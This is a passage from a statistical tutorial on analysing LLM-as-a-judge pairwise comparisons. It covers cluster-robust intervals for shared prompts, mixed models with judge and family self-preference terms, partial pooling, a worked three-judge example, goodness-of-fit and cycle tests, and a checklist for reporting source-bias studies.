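Covariates describe the differences between responses that the analyst measured. Responses also differ in unmeasured ways, such as an arithmetic slip in one or an unusually good explanation in another. All the judges who read a response react to the same slip or explanation, so their verdicts are not independent evidence about the candidate.

### Why shared texts make verdicts dependent

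If candidate A's answer to one prompt contains a bug, every judge will tend to mark it down, in both presentation orders and against every opponent. Verdicts can also agree because they share a prompt, for example if it asks for code and A is good at code. Verdicts from the same judge share that judge's leanings.

The cost is easiest to see for a simple win rate. If each prompt receives m verdicts, and any two verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n verdicts are worth as much as

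n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose five judges each compare A with B once on 200 prompts, and ρ is 0.4. The 1,000 verdicts are then worth about 385. If A wins half of them, the standard error of its win rate is 2.5 percentage points, not the 1.6 that a standard calculation gives. Adding judges hardly helps, because even an unlimited number of them would make these 200 prompts worth only 500 independent verdicts. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the information.

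Dependence can also make the usual intervals too wide. When two judges compare the same responses, the quality of those responses affects both judgments and cancels from their difference. With a ρ of 0.4, the standard error of that difference is 23% smaller than the value calculated by assuming independence. Ignoring dependence in a crossed design therefore tends to overstate the precision of quality scores and understate that of source effects.

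This matters much more in some datasets than in others. In the data that Liu and colleagues reanalyzed, the 9,706 MT-Bench judgments come from only 80 prompts, or about 121 per prompt. UltraFeedback has 9,010 prompts for 9,726 judgments, so hardly any of its judgments share a prompt.

### Intervals that allow for shared prompts

The simplest remedy keeps the estimates and recalculates their standard errors. For each verdict, the analyst takes the difference between the outcome and the fitted probability, and multiplies it by how much the log-odds change with each parameter. They add up these products within each prompt and measure how much the totals vary from prompt to prompt. If the judges of a prompt all err in the same direction, the totals are large and the standard errors rise. In matrix form, the covariance of the estimates is

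H⁻¹ V H⁻¹

where V measures the variation of the prompt totals and H is the curvature of the log-likelihood. Statisticians call the resulting intervals cluster-robust, with each prompt as a cluster.

Liu and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated data with eight candidates and five judges. The judges had position, length and family effects. All five compared the same two responses to each prompt in the same order, and shared noise accounted for 60% of the variance in the random part of their verdicts. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true probability that one candidate beats another, should be 95%.

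| Fitted model | Treatment of verdicts | Coverage with 1,000 to 10,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Position, length and family terms | Clustered by prompt | 94.4–95.2% |
| Position, length and family terms | Independent | 82.8–84.1% |
| Judge sensitivities only | Clustered by prompt | 55.3%, falling to 36.3% |

The coverage in the second row is what one would expect if the standard errors were almost 30% too small. The intervals in the third row are centered on the wrong value, which clustering can't correct. More data made coverage worse, for the same reason as in Xu and colleagues' simulations.

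Further simulations with 2,500 judgments tested the two problems separately. When the judges had no position, length or family effects, the sensitivity-only model's clustered intervals covered the true value 95.6% of the time. When the verdicts shared no noise, the full model's ordinary intervals covered it 95.0% of the time.

These conditions are favorable because the fitted equation was the one that generated the data. Liu and colleagues also require more prompts than parameters. MT-Bench has 80 prompts, and the scores, sensitivities, position effects and length effects make 64 parameters before any family effects are added. The intervals treat the judges as fixed, so they describe how the results would vary with new prompts but not with different judges.

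### Building a mixed model

A random effect is a coefficient that the model treats as a draw from a distribution whose spread it estimates. A mixed model has both random effects and ordinary, fixed coefficients. It represents the dependence among judgments directly and can also estimate how much judges or responses vary.

The starting point is the full equation with sensitivity, position and source terms. The position effect of judge k becomes

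βₖ = β + bₖ

where β is the average over judges and bₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. If a study has thousands of verdicts per judge, this gives nearly the same position effects as separate coefficients. It is more useful when some judges have few verdicts, or when the analyst wants to predict how a new judge will behave. The normal distribution may fit poorly, though, since a few judges pick one slot almost every time.

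The source term becomes

λₖᵢ = (φ + fₖ) · ownₖᵢ + uₖᵢ

where ownₖᵢ is 1 if judge k is also candidate i, and 0 otherwise. The average self-preference is φ, and fₖ is judge k's departure from it. The last term, uₖᵢ, is judge k's liking for candidate i for any other reason. Sibling preference can enter in the same way as self-preference.

The uₖᵢ term matters most for the interval around φ. Unrelated judges also disagree about a candidate, as the summary-judging study showed. A statistical model without uₖᵢ leaves out this variation, so its interval for φ is too narrow. If each judge has only one model of its own in the study, its verdicts aren't enough to separate fₖ from uₖᵢ for that model. The statistical model can still be used to compare the spread of judges' support for their own responses with the spread for other responses.

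Quality also varies within a candidate. The next step replaces θᵢ with

θᵢ + cᵢₚ + rᵢₚₘ

Here cᵢₚ is how much better candidate i does on prompt p than it usually does, and rᵢₚₘ is how much better its m-th response to that prompt is than its typical response to it. Most evaluations collect one response per candidate and prompt, which identifies only the sum of these terms. Separating them requires at least two responses per candidate and prompt. The distinction affects how an evaluator should spend money, because sampling more responses to the same prompt averages out r, but only adding prompts averages out c.

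With all the terms in place, the log-odds that judge k picks i, shown first, over j are

γₖ(θᵢ + cᵢₚ + rᵢₚₘ − θⱼ − cⱼₚ − rⱼₚₘ) + β + bₖ + λₖᵢ − λₖⱼ

The new quality terms are inside the parentheses, so a sensitive judge reacts more strongly to an unusually good response.

Some designs can't support these terms. In the In-House dataset, each of the 990 questions compares a different pair of the 45 candidates. If a candidate does unexpectedly well on a question, the data can't show whether it is good at that question or good against that opponent.

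Quality scores in this model also describe each candidate's typical response, whereas Bradley–Terry scores average over good and bad ones, so scores from the two models are not directly comparable. Suppose A leads B by 1, the judge has a sensitivity of 1, and each candidate's responses vary with a standard deviation of 1. A's typical response beats B's typical response 73% of the time, but A wins only about 68% of comparisons over all prompts.

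### What a prompt intercept measures

A random intercept for each prompt is easy to add in mixed-model software, but it doesn't capture the prompt's difficulty, because the outcome in these models is whether the first response wins. A hard prompt that worsens both responses equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, the documentation of the BradleyTerry2 package, gives the example of rain during a contest, which cancels out if it affects both players alike.

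An intercept also doesn't capture a difference in quality. Suppose a judge has no position effect and favors A's response to a prompt with log-odds of 2. The log-odds that the first response wins are then 2 when A comes first and −2 when B does, so the best intercept is zero, the same as if the responses were equally good. When each pair is judged in both orders, the intercept measures only whether the first slot does unusually well on that prompt.

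If a prompt has just one pair in one order, a random intercept represents the difference between the two responses. Candidate-by-prompt effects are safer because their sign changes when the responses swap positions, so they work for any mixture of pairs and orders.

Difficulty can still affect how clearly a prompt separates the candidates, since all of them may answer a very easy prompt equally well. An analyst can represent this by multiplying θᵢ − θⱼ by a number specific to each prompt, which is near zero when the prompt barely separates the candidates.

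### Partial pooling

Random effects change the estimates for individual judges too. A judge with few verdicts may appear to have a strong self-preference by chance, and the model moves such an estimate toward the average of the others. This is called partial pooling. The pooled estimate is

average + w × (separate estimate − average)

where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²). Here τ is the spread of true self-preference between judges, and SE is the standard error of the separate estimate. The average gives more weight to precise estimates.

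This invented example has four judges. The last two columns show the pooled estimates for two values of τ.

| Judge | Separate estimate | Standard error | Pooled, τ = 0.3 | Pooled, τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a τ of 0.3, the average is 0.50. Judge A's weight is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2, so its estimate falls from 1.20 to 0.64. Judge B's weight is 0.8, so its estimate changes little. B's estimate is now slightly higher than A's, although A's separate estimate was much higher.

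Pooled estimates have smaller errors on average if the judges resemble draws from one distribution. They can mislead about an unusual judge, because pooling treats part of that judge's self-preference as chance variation. An audit of one named judge should therefore also report the separate estimate.

### Why four or five families are too few

With a τ of 0.6, judge A again ranks as the most biased, so the top rank depends on τ. Software would estimate τ from the data, but four judges provide very little information about it. For the estimates in the table, a standard 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to almost 2.

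The same problem arises for the spread between model families. Even if an evaluator measured each family's preference without error, the number of families would limit how precisely they could estimate the spread. The table below gives 95% intervals for the true spread when the estimated spread is 1, assuming a normal distribution.

| Families | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
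| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

More prompts don't narrow these intervals, because they only make each family's estimate more precise. Sampling error makes the spread even harder to estimate. If the true spread equals the standard error of each family's estimate, the usual method will estimate a spread of exactly zero in about a third of studies with four families. The model would then estimate the same preference for all four families.

 

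If we treat Awuni and colleagues' four column-wise contrasts as independent, the estimated spread between families is about 1.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0 to roughly 8. The published interval for the average contrast, 5.3 to 8.4 points, applies to these four families on new prompts. An interval for language-model families in general would be wider, from about 3 to 10 points.

With four or five families, an analyst should give each one its own fixed coefficient. Alternatively, the analyst can use a Bayesian model with an explicit prior for the spread among families, and fit it under several priors to show how much the choice of prior affects the results. Ordinary disagreement, uₖᵢ, is easier to treat as random because even a small study has many combinations of judge and candidate.

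### Estimating an item covariate with BradleyTerry2

Comparisons can't separate a fixed property of an item from a free quality score for that item. BradleyTerry2 gets around this by replacing the free score with

θᵢ = cxᵢ + Uᵢ

where xᵢ is the property and Uᵢ is leftover quality, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The coefficient c now has a unique estimate because the model assumes that leftover quality is unrelated to the property.

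*Bradley-Terry Models in R* illustrates this with fights between lizards. Each extra unit of body length raised a lizard's log-odds of winning by 0.205, with a standard error of 0.116. The ability not explained by length had a standard deviation of 1.126, so lizards of the same length still differed a lot in ability. Adding head length and two measures of throat color lowered the standard deviation only to 1.110, although the documentation calls it "much reduced". If longer lizards tend to be more experienced fighters, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of experience.

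The assumption is much riskier for source effects. In the earlier example with one judge and four candidates, the two candidates from the judge's own family had fitted scores of 1.00 and 0.40, and the other two had −0.40 and −1.00. If xᵢ marks the judge's own family, this model estimates a family preference of 1.40, the whole difference between the two averages, because it assumes that the families are equally good, much as a penalty did in that example. The standard error doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

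A study with judges from several families can use random effects more safely. The analyst estimates each candidate's quality as a free parameter and makes only the judge-by-candidate terms uₖᵢ random. The model then assumes that judges' other leanings are unrelated to family, but it allows the families to differ in quality.

### Correlated impressions and unequal variances

Thurstone's general model describes variation within candidates in another way. Each candidate has a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢᵢ, and two candidates have a covariance σᵢⱼ. The probability that i beats j is

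Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √sᵢⱼ), with sᵢⱼ = σᵢᵢ + σⱼⱼ − 2σᵢⱼ

Suppose A and B are similar models that do well and badly on the same prompts. A's mean is 0.5 and B's is 0, both variances are 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The variance of the difference is only 0.2, so A's small advantage is enough for it to beat B 87% of the time. C has a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 1, and is uncorrelated with A and B. A beats C only 66% of the time, although C is slightly weaker than B. No single score per candidate can produce this pattern, because a Bradley–Terry model would have to give A a more than 87% chance of beating C.

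Covariance can also describe which preferences occur together across judges. Cattelan analyzes the choices of 303 students who compared six European universities and finds that those who strongly preferred Barcelona also tended to prefer Milan. Family preference among language-model judges would produce a similar correlation, since a judge that favors one Qwen model would tend to favor the other.

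However, comparisons do not determine the whole covariance matrix. For three items, Cattelan gives one matrix with variances of 1 and no correlations, and another with variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25 and two positive covariances. In both, the difference between any two items has a variance of 2, so comparisons cannot distinguish the two matrices. In the university data, two equally good solutions give correlations of 0.06 and −0.06 between Barcelona and London, so even the sign of a correlation may depend on a convention. Only the relative sizes of the variances of differences have a clear meaning.

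These models also need many repetitions. In one of Cattelan's simulations, 100 judges each made all six comparisons among four items, and maximum likelihood estimated a variance of 4 with a typical error of 1.75. Few studies have 100 language-model judges, but prompts can serve as the repetitions if every candidate answers each of them. The models are also difficult to compute, because the probability of one student's 15 choices is a 15-dimensional integral. Pairwise likelihood is a shortcut that multiplies the joint probabilities of two choices at a time, which requires only two-dimensional integrals.

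Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, included covariance in models of about 1.37 million human votes on 129 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. They used the logistic curve in place of Φ. To limit the number of parameters, they built the covariance from a separate variance for each chatbot and a few shared factors. Across the 30 versions they fitted, including covariance changed the lower rankings more than the top ones, which were stable.

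This doesn't show which rankings are better. The large improvement in fit came from a different extension, which let the tendency to tie vary between pairs. With 20 factors for ties, that extension has 2,580 parameters for 3,455 pairs of chatbots, so a close fit to the observed ties is unsurprising.

Ameli and colleagues' covariance also does not correct intervals for shared prompts, because their likelihood treats the votes as independent. Since √sᵢⱼ is always positive, the covariance can change how far a pair's predicted win probability is from one half, but not which candidate is more likely to win. The model therefore still needs a source term to capture a judge's preference for its own responses.

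### The judge-sensitivity models of 2026

The four judge-sensitivity models introduced so far all date from 2026 and differ mainly in what they add to the sensitivity.

| Model | Log-odds that judge k prefers i to j | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ) | Position, source, shared prompts |
| Qian and colleagues | (θᵢ − θⱼ)/σₖ | Source, shared prompts |
| Yu and colleagues | γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Uₖ · (Vᵢ − Vⱼ) | Position, explicit source terms, shared prompts |
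| Liu and colleagues | γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + position + length + family | Disagreement unrelated to length or family |

Xu and colleagues' model, from January 2026, is the simplest. To compute intervals, they assume that each comparison is a fresh random draw of two candidates and a judge. The intervals had close to 95% coverage in simulations that met this assumption, but a study in which 20 judges read the same responses violates it.

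Qian and colleagues average the two orders before fitting their model, BT-σ. They show that without the constant σₖ, fitting all the judges' reported probabilities together gives the same scores as averaging them first, so a consistent judge gets no more weight than an erratic one. The estimated constants were strongly related to how rarely a judge's preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. However, a consistent judge can still be unfair, since one that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle.

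Yu and colleagues add terms for patterns of disagreement, where Uₖ describes the judge and Vᵢ the candidate. In a simulation with six judges reliable on mathematics and three reliable on coding, their model recovered the right ranking in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 35 for the sensitivity-only model and none for a model that pooled all judges.

They also tested the model against a strong bias by adding a source that favored a fixed group of candidates and supplied about as many comparisons as all the other judges combined. This table gives the rank correlation between each model's rankings before and after the addition.

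| Dataset | With disagreement patterns | Sensitivity only |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | −0.27 |
| In-House | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The patterns helped on three datasets, but only the UltraFeedback ranking stayed reasonably close to the original.

Yu and colleagues' intervals narrow as judges make more comparisons, whether on new prompts or in new runs on the same ones. Repeating a comparison of the same two responses measures more precisely how the judge rates them, but adds little information about the candidates. An analyst who treats these repeats as independent will get intervals that are too narrow.

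### Software

No package described in these sources fits the full mixed model. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* says BradleyTerry2 supports only one random effect per item and can't yet fit random effects for judges. The package also uses penalized quasi-likelihood, an approximation that Cattelan says performs poorly with binary data. Ameli and colleagues' Python package, leaderbot, handles ties and covariance but works from total wins and ties for each pair, so it has no terms for judges or presentation order.

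Standard mixed-model packages can't estimate judge sensitivities either, because each sensitivity multiplies a score that is also unknown. A general Bayesian program such as Stan can fit the whole equation. But Liu and colleagues' equation, with intervals clustered by prompt, is simpler and usually sufficient for ranking a fixed set of candidates with a fixed panel of judges. The mixed model is worth the extra work when the analyst wants to predict how new judges will behave or decide whether to pay for more prompts, responses or judges.

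## A worked analysis, with checks on the fitted model

An invented example with known values shows how the terms combine. Candidate A comes from model family a and candidate B from family b. Judges a, b and c come from families a, b and c, so judge c is unrelated to either candidate. Every judge has a sensitivity of 1. In log-odds, A's quality advantage over B is 0.4, each judge's position effect is 0.6, and judges a and b each favor their own family by 0.5.

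### Recovering every term by hand

When A comes first, judge a's log-odds of choosing it are 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.5, a probability of 0.818. When A comes second, they are 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3, a probability of 0.574. For judge b the family preference counts against A, and for judge c there is none.

| Judge | Chance of choosing A, A first | Chance of choosing A, A second | Average | Half-sum of log-odds | Half-difference of log-odds |
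|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.818 | 0.574 | 0.696 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.622 | 0.332 | 0.477 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.731 | 0.450 | 0.591 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An evaluator who averages over the two orders finds that judge a picks its own family's candidate 69.6% of the time and judge b only 52.3%. Judge a looks strongly biased and judge b almost fair, although their biases are equal. As in the row-wise contrast, the evaluator mistakes a difference in quality for a difference in bias.

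In the last two columns, the half-difference is the position effect, which is 0.6 for all three judges. The half-sum combines quality with any family preference. For judge c, the half-sum is quality alone, so A leads by 0.4. Judge a's family preference is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and judge b's is 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5.

Subtracting the averaged percentages instead would give 10.5 points for judge a and 11.4 for judge b. The two figures differ because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability more when the probability is close to 50%.

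### Removing or biasing the outside judge

Without judge c, the two-family problem returns. Both of these solutions reproduce the four remaining probabilities exactly:

| | A's quality advantage | Judge a's family preference | Judge b's family preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternative | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the alternative, judge a is fair and judge b is very biased. Only the average preference, 0.5, is the same in both rows.

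Suppose judge c is back in the study but leans toward A by 0.2 for reasons unrelated to quality. Its half-sum rises to 0.6, and the analyst reads this as A's quality advantage. Judge a's estimated preference falls to 0.3 and judge b's rises to 0.7. The fit is still perfect, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from these verdicts. The average of the two estimated preferences is again 0.5, so it is the safest number to report from a study with one outside judge.

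### Standard errors with shared prompts

The estimated log-odds in a cell (one judge and one order) have a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of independent judgments and p the chance of choosing A. With 200 judgments per cell, the variances are 0.0335 and 0.0205 for judge a, and 0.0254 and 0.0202 for judge c. Judge a's family preference is its half-sum minus judge c's, so its variance is a quarter of the total:

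(0.0335 + 0.0205 + 0.0254 + 0.0202) / 4 = 0.0249

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.16, so a 95% interval around 0.5 runs from 0.19 to 0.81. The average preference of judges a and b has a standard error of 0.08, because judge c's verdicts cancel out. The difference between their preferences counts judge c's verdicts twice, and its standard error is 0.26. These 1,200 judgments are enough to show that judges favor their own families, but not that two judges do so equally.

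The effect of shared prompts on these figures depends on how the evaluator distributes the prompts. Suppose two verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6 if they come from the same judge and 0.4 if from different judges.

| Source of the 200 judgments per cell | Standard error, judge a's preference | Standard error, quality |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgments | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 200 prompts, the same for every judge | 0.14 | 0.13 |
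| 200 prompts per judge, none in common | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 40 prompts, the same for every judge, five verdicts each | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Giving every judge the same 200 prompts makes the estimate of the source effect slightly more precise than the simple formula implies. Repeating verdicts on 40 prompts makes it much less precise, and the interval for judge a's preference then runs from 0.02 to 0.98. In practice an analyst doesn't know the correlations, but the cluster-robust formula from the previous section estimates their effect from the data.

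Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared clustered and simple standard errors on ordinary benchmarks. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller also advises against lowering a model's sampling temperature to reduce noise. A judge that picks a response 55% of the time when sampling will pick it every time at a temperature of zero. Repeated verdicts then agree almost perfectly, but they add no information about other prompts.

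Showing that a bias is negligible takes more data than showing that it exists. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a common convention that treats an effect as negligible if its whole interval lies between −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds. Meeting this standard for an unbiased judge in this example would take about 540 independent judgments per cell, even if the estimate were exactly zero. The range may be too wide for a close leaderboard, since a shift of 0.18 raises a candidate's chance of winning an even matchup from 50% to 54.5%.

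### Comparing observed and fitted cells

The most direct check compares the number of times each judge chose A in each order with the number the model predicts. This check requires the model to have fewer parameters than there are cells. The worked example has six cells, and a model that gives each judge its own position effect has six parameters, so it would fit any data perfectly.

Suppose an analyst assumes one position effect for all three judges, but judge c has none. The Pearson residual in the last column is the observed count minus the fitted count, divided by the standard deviation expected from chance.

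| Cell | Choices of A out of 200 | Fitted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a, A first | 164 | 155.6 | 1.4 |
| Judge a, A second | 115 | 123.4 | −1.2 |
| Judge b, A first | 124 | 114.1 | 1.4 |
| Judge b, A second | 66 | 75.9 | −1.4 |
| Judge c, A first | 120 | 138.4 | −2.8 |
| Judge c, A second | 120 | 101.6 | 2.6 |

The squared residuals add up to 22.3 on two degrees of freedom, a total so large that independent judgments would produce it by chance only about once in 70,000 studies. The largest residuals belong to judge c and have opposite signs in the two orders, which suggests that judge c's position effect is the source of the misfit. The wrong assumption also lowers judge a's estimated family preference from 0.50 to 0.44.

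With many candidates, it helps to combine the residuals for each one and plot them against properties the model leaves out. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* does this with data on lizard fights. In a model that uses only body length, the residuals rise with a measure of throat color, and throat color is a useful predictor. In a judging study, a similar plot against response length or the number of lists could reveal a missing covariate.

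An analyst can also test a term by fitting the model with and without it and comparing the deviance, which is twice the gap in log-likelihood between the model and a perfect fit. In the package's baseball example, adding home advantage lowers the deviance from 44.1 to 38.6. If home advantage had no effect, a drop at least that large would occur about 2% of the time. When judgments share prompts, this test overstates the evidence for the added term, and a confidence interval clustered by prompt is safer.

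### Predicting held-out prompts

A model can fit its own data well simply because it has many parameters. Testing its predictions on verdicts left out of the fitting is fairer, and this test gave the clearest evidence for position terms in Liu and colleagues' data. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues recommend choosing between models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from the others, and then examining the best model's coefficients. For judging data, the analyst should leave out whole prompts, because otherwise the model may predict one judge's verdict from another judge's verdict on the same two responses.

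Log loss remains a weak test for source effects. In the worked example, the full model's expected log loss is 0.621. Leaving out position raises it to 0.661, but leaving out family preference raises it only to 0.639, even though every comparison pairs a relative of judge a with a relative of judge b.

Held-out prediction also can't show that a model is unidentified. Without judge c, the two solutions predict every future verdict by judges a and b equally well, although they differ in which judge is biased.

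### Position effects that change with the quality gap

The model assumes that being first adds 0.6 to a response's log-odds of being chosen, however much the two responses differ in quality. Percentages are a poor test of this assumption, because the same shift in log-odds changes them less when one response is strongly favored.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo generally gave more consistent verdicts across the two orders when the candidates differed more in quality. This doesn't show that the position effect itself changes.

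A better check divides the pairs into groups by quality gap and calculates the half-difference of the log-odds in each group. If it stays near 0.6, the constant is adequate. If it falls from, say, 0.9 for close pairs to 0.3 for lopsided ones, the analyst can replace β with

β + δ|θᵢ − θⱼ|

where δ would be negative. The quality gaps should come from other judges or other prompts, because chance errors in a judge's own verdicts would affect both the grouping and the half-differences.

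This problem does little harm to the source estimates when the design shows every pair in both orders. Each pair's position effect, whatever its size, raises the log-odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other, so it cancels from the half-sum. The problem matters more when the orders are unbalanced.

### Perfect separation

If judge a chose A in all 200 comparisons with A first, neither the half-sum nor the half-difference would have a finite estimate, a problem called separation. An undefeated candidate causes the same problem, but in a model with source terms, it can affect a single judge even when every candidate has both wins and losses.

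Software does not always give a warning. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* reports an ability of 36.7 for one lizard, with a standard error of 39 million and a p-value of 1.0000. The lizard probably won all its recorded fights, although the p-value, taken literally, means there is no evidence that it differs from the reference level. A very large coefficient with an enormous standard error is therefore a reason to check the raw counts.

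The package's bias-reduced option always gives finite estimates. For a single cell, the correction amounts to adding half a choice to each side. A judge that chose A 200 times out of 200 gets log-odds of log(200.5/0.5) = 6.0, while one that chose A 20 times out of 20 gets 3.7, so the estimate depends heavily on how many judgments the evaluator collected. The lower end of a likelihood interval, which is 4.6 for 200 judgments and 2.3 for 20, is more informative to report. The correction barely matters in cells with plenty of data and no separation. In the package's journal citation example, it changes the largest coefficient from −2.949 to −2.944.

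### Testing for cycles

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, so no set of quality scores can reproduce a cycle in a judge's preferences.

The sum for the three invented candidates in the first section is −0.23, with a standard error of 0.66, so there is no sign of a problem. An analyst should calculate these sums from half-sums over both orders to cancel position effects.

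Counting cycles is a poor test because it ignores how large the violations are. The test in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) instead adds up the squared differences between each pair's average result and the result the scores predict. In the paper's simulation of 30 items, with ten comparisons per pair and cyclic preferences in two groups of three, this test detected the problem 82% of the time, compared with 8% for counting cycles. A test with no ability to detect cycles would flag a problem 5% of the time.

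Their main results are for continuous outcomes such as winning margins. For two-outcome verdicts, the deviance of the Bradley–Terry model serves the same purpose. In the citation example, four journals give six pairs, and the model estimates three score differences, which leaves three degrees of freedom. The deviance is 4.3, which is not unusually large for three degrees of freedom.

Singh and Davidov prove that their test can't detect cycles if the comparisons contain no closed loops. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which compare every candidate only with a fixed baseline, have no loops. The test can also lose power when most pairs have few comparisons. In one very uneven design, restricting the test to pairs with at least ten comparisons raised the detection rate from 11% to 68%.

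### How often judges are non-transitive

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (ICML 2025) looked for cycles in judges' preferences on AlpacaEval. Judges compared three candidates at a time on each of its 805 instructions, in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the candidates differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the difference in quality.

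These rates depend heavily on the treatment of ties. Xu, Ruis and colleagues counted any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counted inconsistent combinations of ties and wins as non-transitive. Even a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly can fail this test. If it prefers A to B and B to C with a probability of 52% each, it prefers A to C with a probability of 54%, so the result is two ties and a win. Without the tie band, GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate fell to 2.9% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates fell to 2% or less.

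According to recent work summarized in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), intransitivity is common and is worse for weaker judges. The comparison between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo supports the claim about weaker judges only if near-ties are counted. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a strong position effect, so averaging over the two orders left many of its preferences close to 50%.

Position was involved in almost all the remaining cases too. Of GPT-4-Turbo's 180 non-transitive cases in the four groups of candidates, 178 came from instructions on which at least one of the three preferences reversed when the order changed. The researchers conclude from the other two that position bias is not the only cause, but that is very little evidence. The 178 cases don't prove that position caused the cycles either, because close comparisons make both reversals and cycles more likely.

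The study found no cycles among 20 models when comparing whole candidates, but it did find smaller departures from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo as a candidate won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The gap is 0.19 in log-odds, and its standard error would be about 0.13 if each win rate came from 805 independent verdicts. Averaging over orders and prompts can also create such gaps without cyclic preferences.

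The choice of baseline still affected the rankings. When the researchers ranked all 20 models by win rate against each model in turn, only 20% kept the same rank throughout. Many models were nearly tied, so chance probably explains some of these changes. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, after correcting for length. Xu, Ruis and colleagues consider the Bradley–Terry model sufficient for ranking, and their data support this.

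Other kinds of preference may be less orderly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b's choices in moral dilemmas, not its judgments of responses. The choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The violations remained after controls for order. The rule holds for Thurstone's Case V but not for his general model, as the earlier example with correlated impressions shows, so choices can violate it without forming cycles. The paper, however, treats the rule as a property of every model in which choices are noisy readings of one ranking, including Thurstone's.

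If a test finds cycles, the analyst can add a cyclic part to the model. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits the log-odds for each pair into a difference in scores and a remainder that captures cycles, and uses covariates to help explain the pattern. Before using such a model, the analyst should check whether a few groups of three produce most of the misfit. If a judge switches criteria between coding and writing prompts, for example, the model may need separate scores for each task.

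### What a report should state

Existing checklists cover part of what readers need. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks authors to state whether a language model evaluated other models' outputs or annotated other text. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) asks for sensitivity to position, the share of comparisons that received a decision, and uncertainty that accounts for clustering. A study of source bias should state the following:

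1. The effect it estimates (self-preference, family preference or a label effect), and whether this includes preferences that work through style or length.
2. The exact versions of the judges and candidates, their families, the judge's instructions and temperature, and any information about authorship in the prompt.
3. The number of prompts, responses per prompt and verdicts per response pair. Miller recommends giving the number of clusters next to the number of questions.
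4. The raw counts for every judge, pair and order, with ties and unreadable verdicts listed separately.
5. The full equation, including constraints and penalties, and the result of the rank check.
6. Each judge's position effect and sensitivity.
7. Each source effect in log-odds, with an interval clustered by prompt and its meaning for two equally good responses. With 200 shared prompts in the worked example, judge a's effect would be 0.50 (0.22 to 0.78), which raises its own family's chance of winning from 50% to 62%.
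8. The estimates without each outside judge in turn, and any human votes or checkable answers that support the quality scores.
9. The largest residuals, the log loss on held-out prompts, any separation, and the test for cycles.
10. The choices the researchers made after seeing the data. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* recommends repeating the selected comparison on data that played no part in those choices.

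## Where current evaluation practice falls short

Few evaluators fit the full equation. Most report win rates and rely on simpler safeguards, such as randomizing response order or using several judges. The biases are well known. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google warns in its guidance that judges may favor long answers, react to the order of the options, and give higher scores to responses from related models. This table shows how each common practice addresses these biases.

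| Practice | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate from one judge | Nothing | Position and source effects, the judge's taste, the choice of opponents |
| Random order | The average advantage of one slot | Flattened quality gaps, extra noise, source effects |
| Both orders, with reversals counted as ties | The advantage of one slot, and the extra noise | Flattened quality gaps, source effects |
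| Excluding judges from the candidate's family | Self-preference and family preference | Other leanings of the remaining judges |
| Panel of judges | Part of each judge's individual leanings | Biases that the judges share |
| Adjustment toward the panel's consensus | One judge's departures from the others | Biases of the majority |
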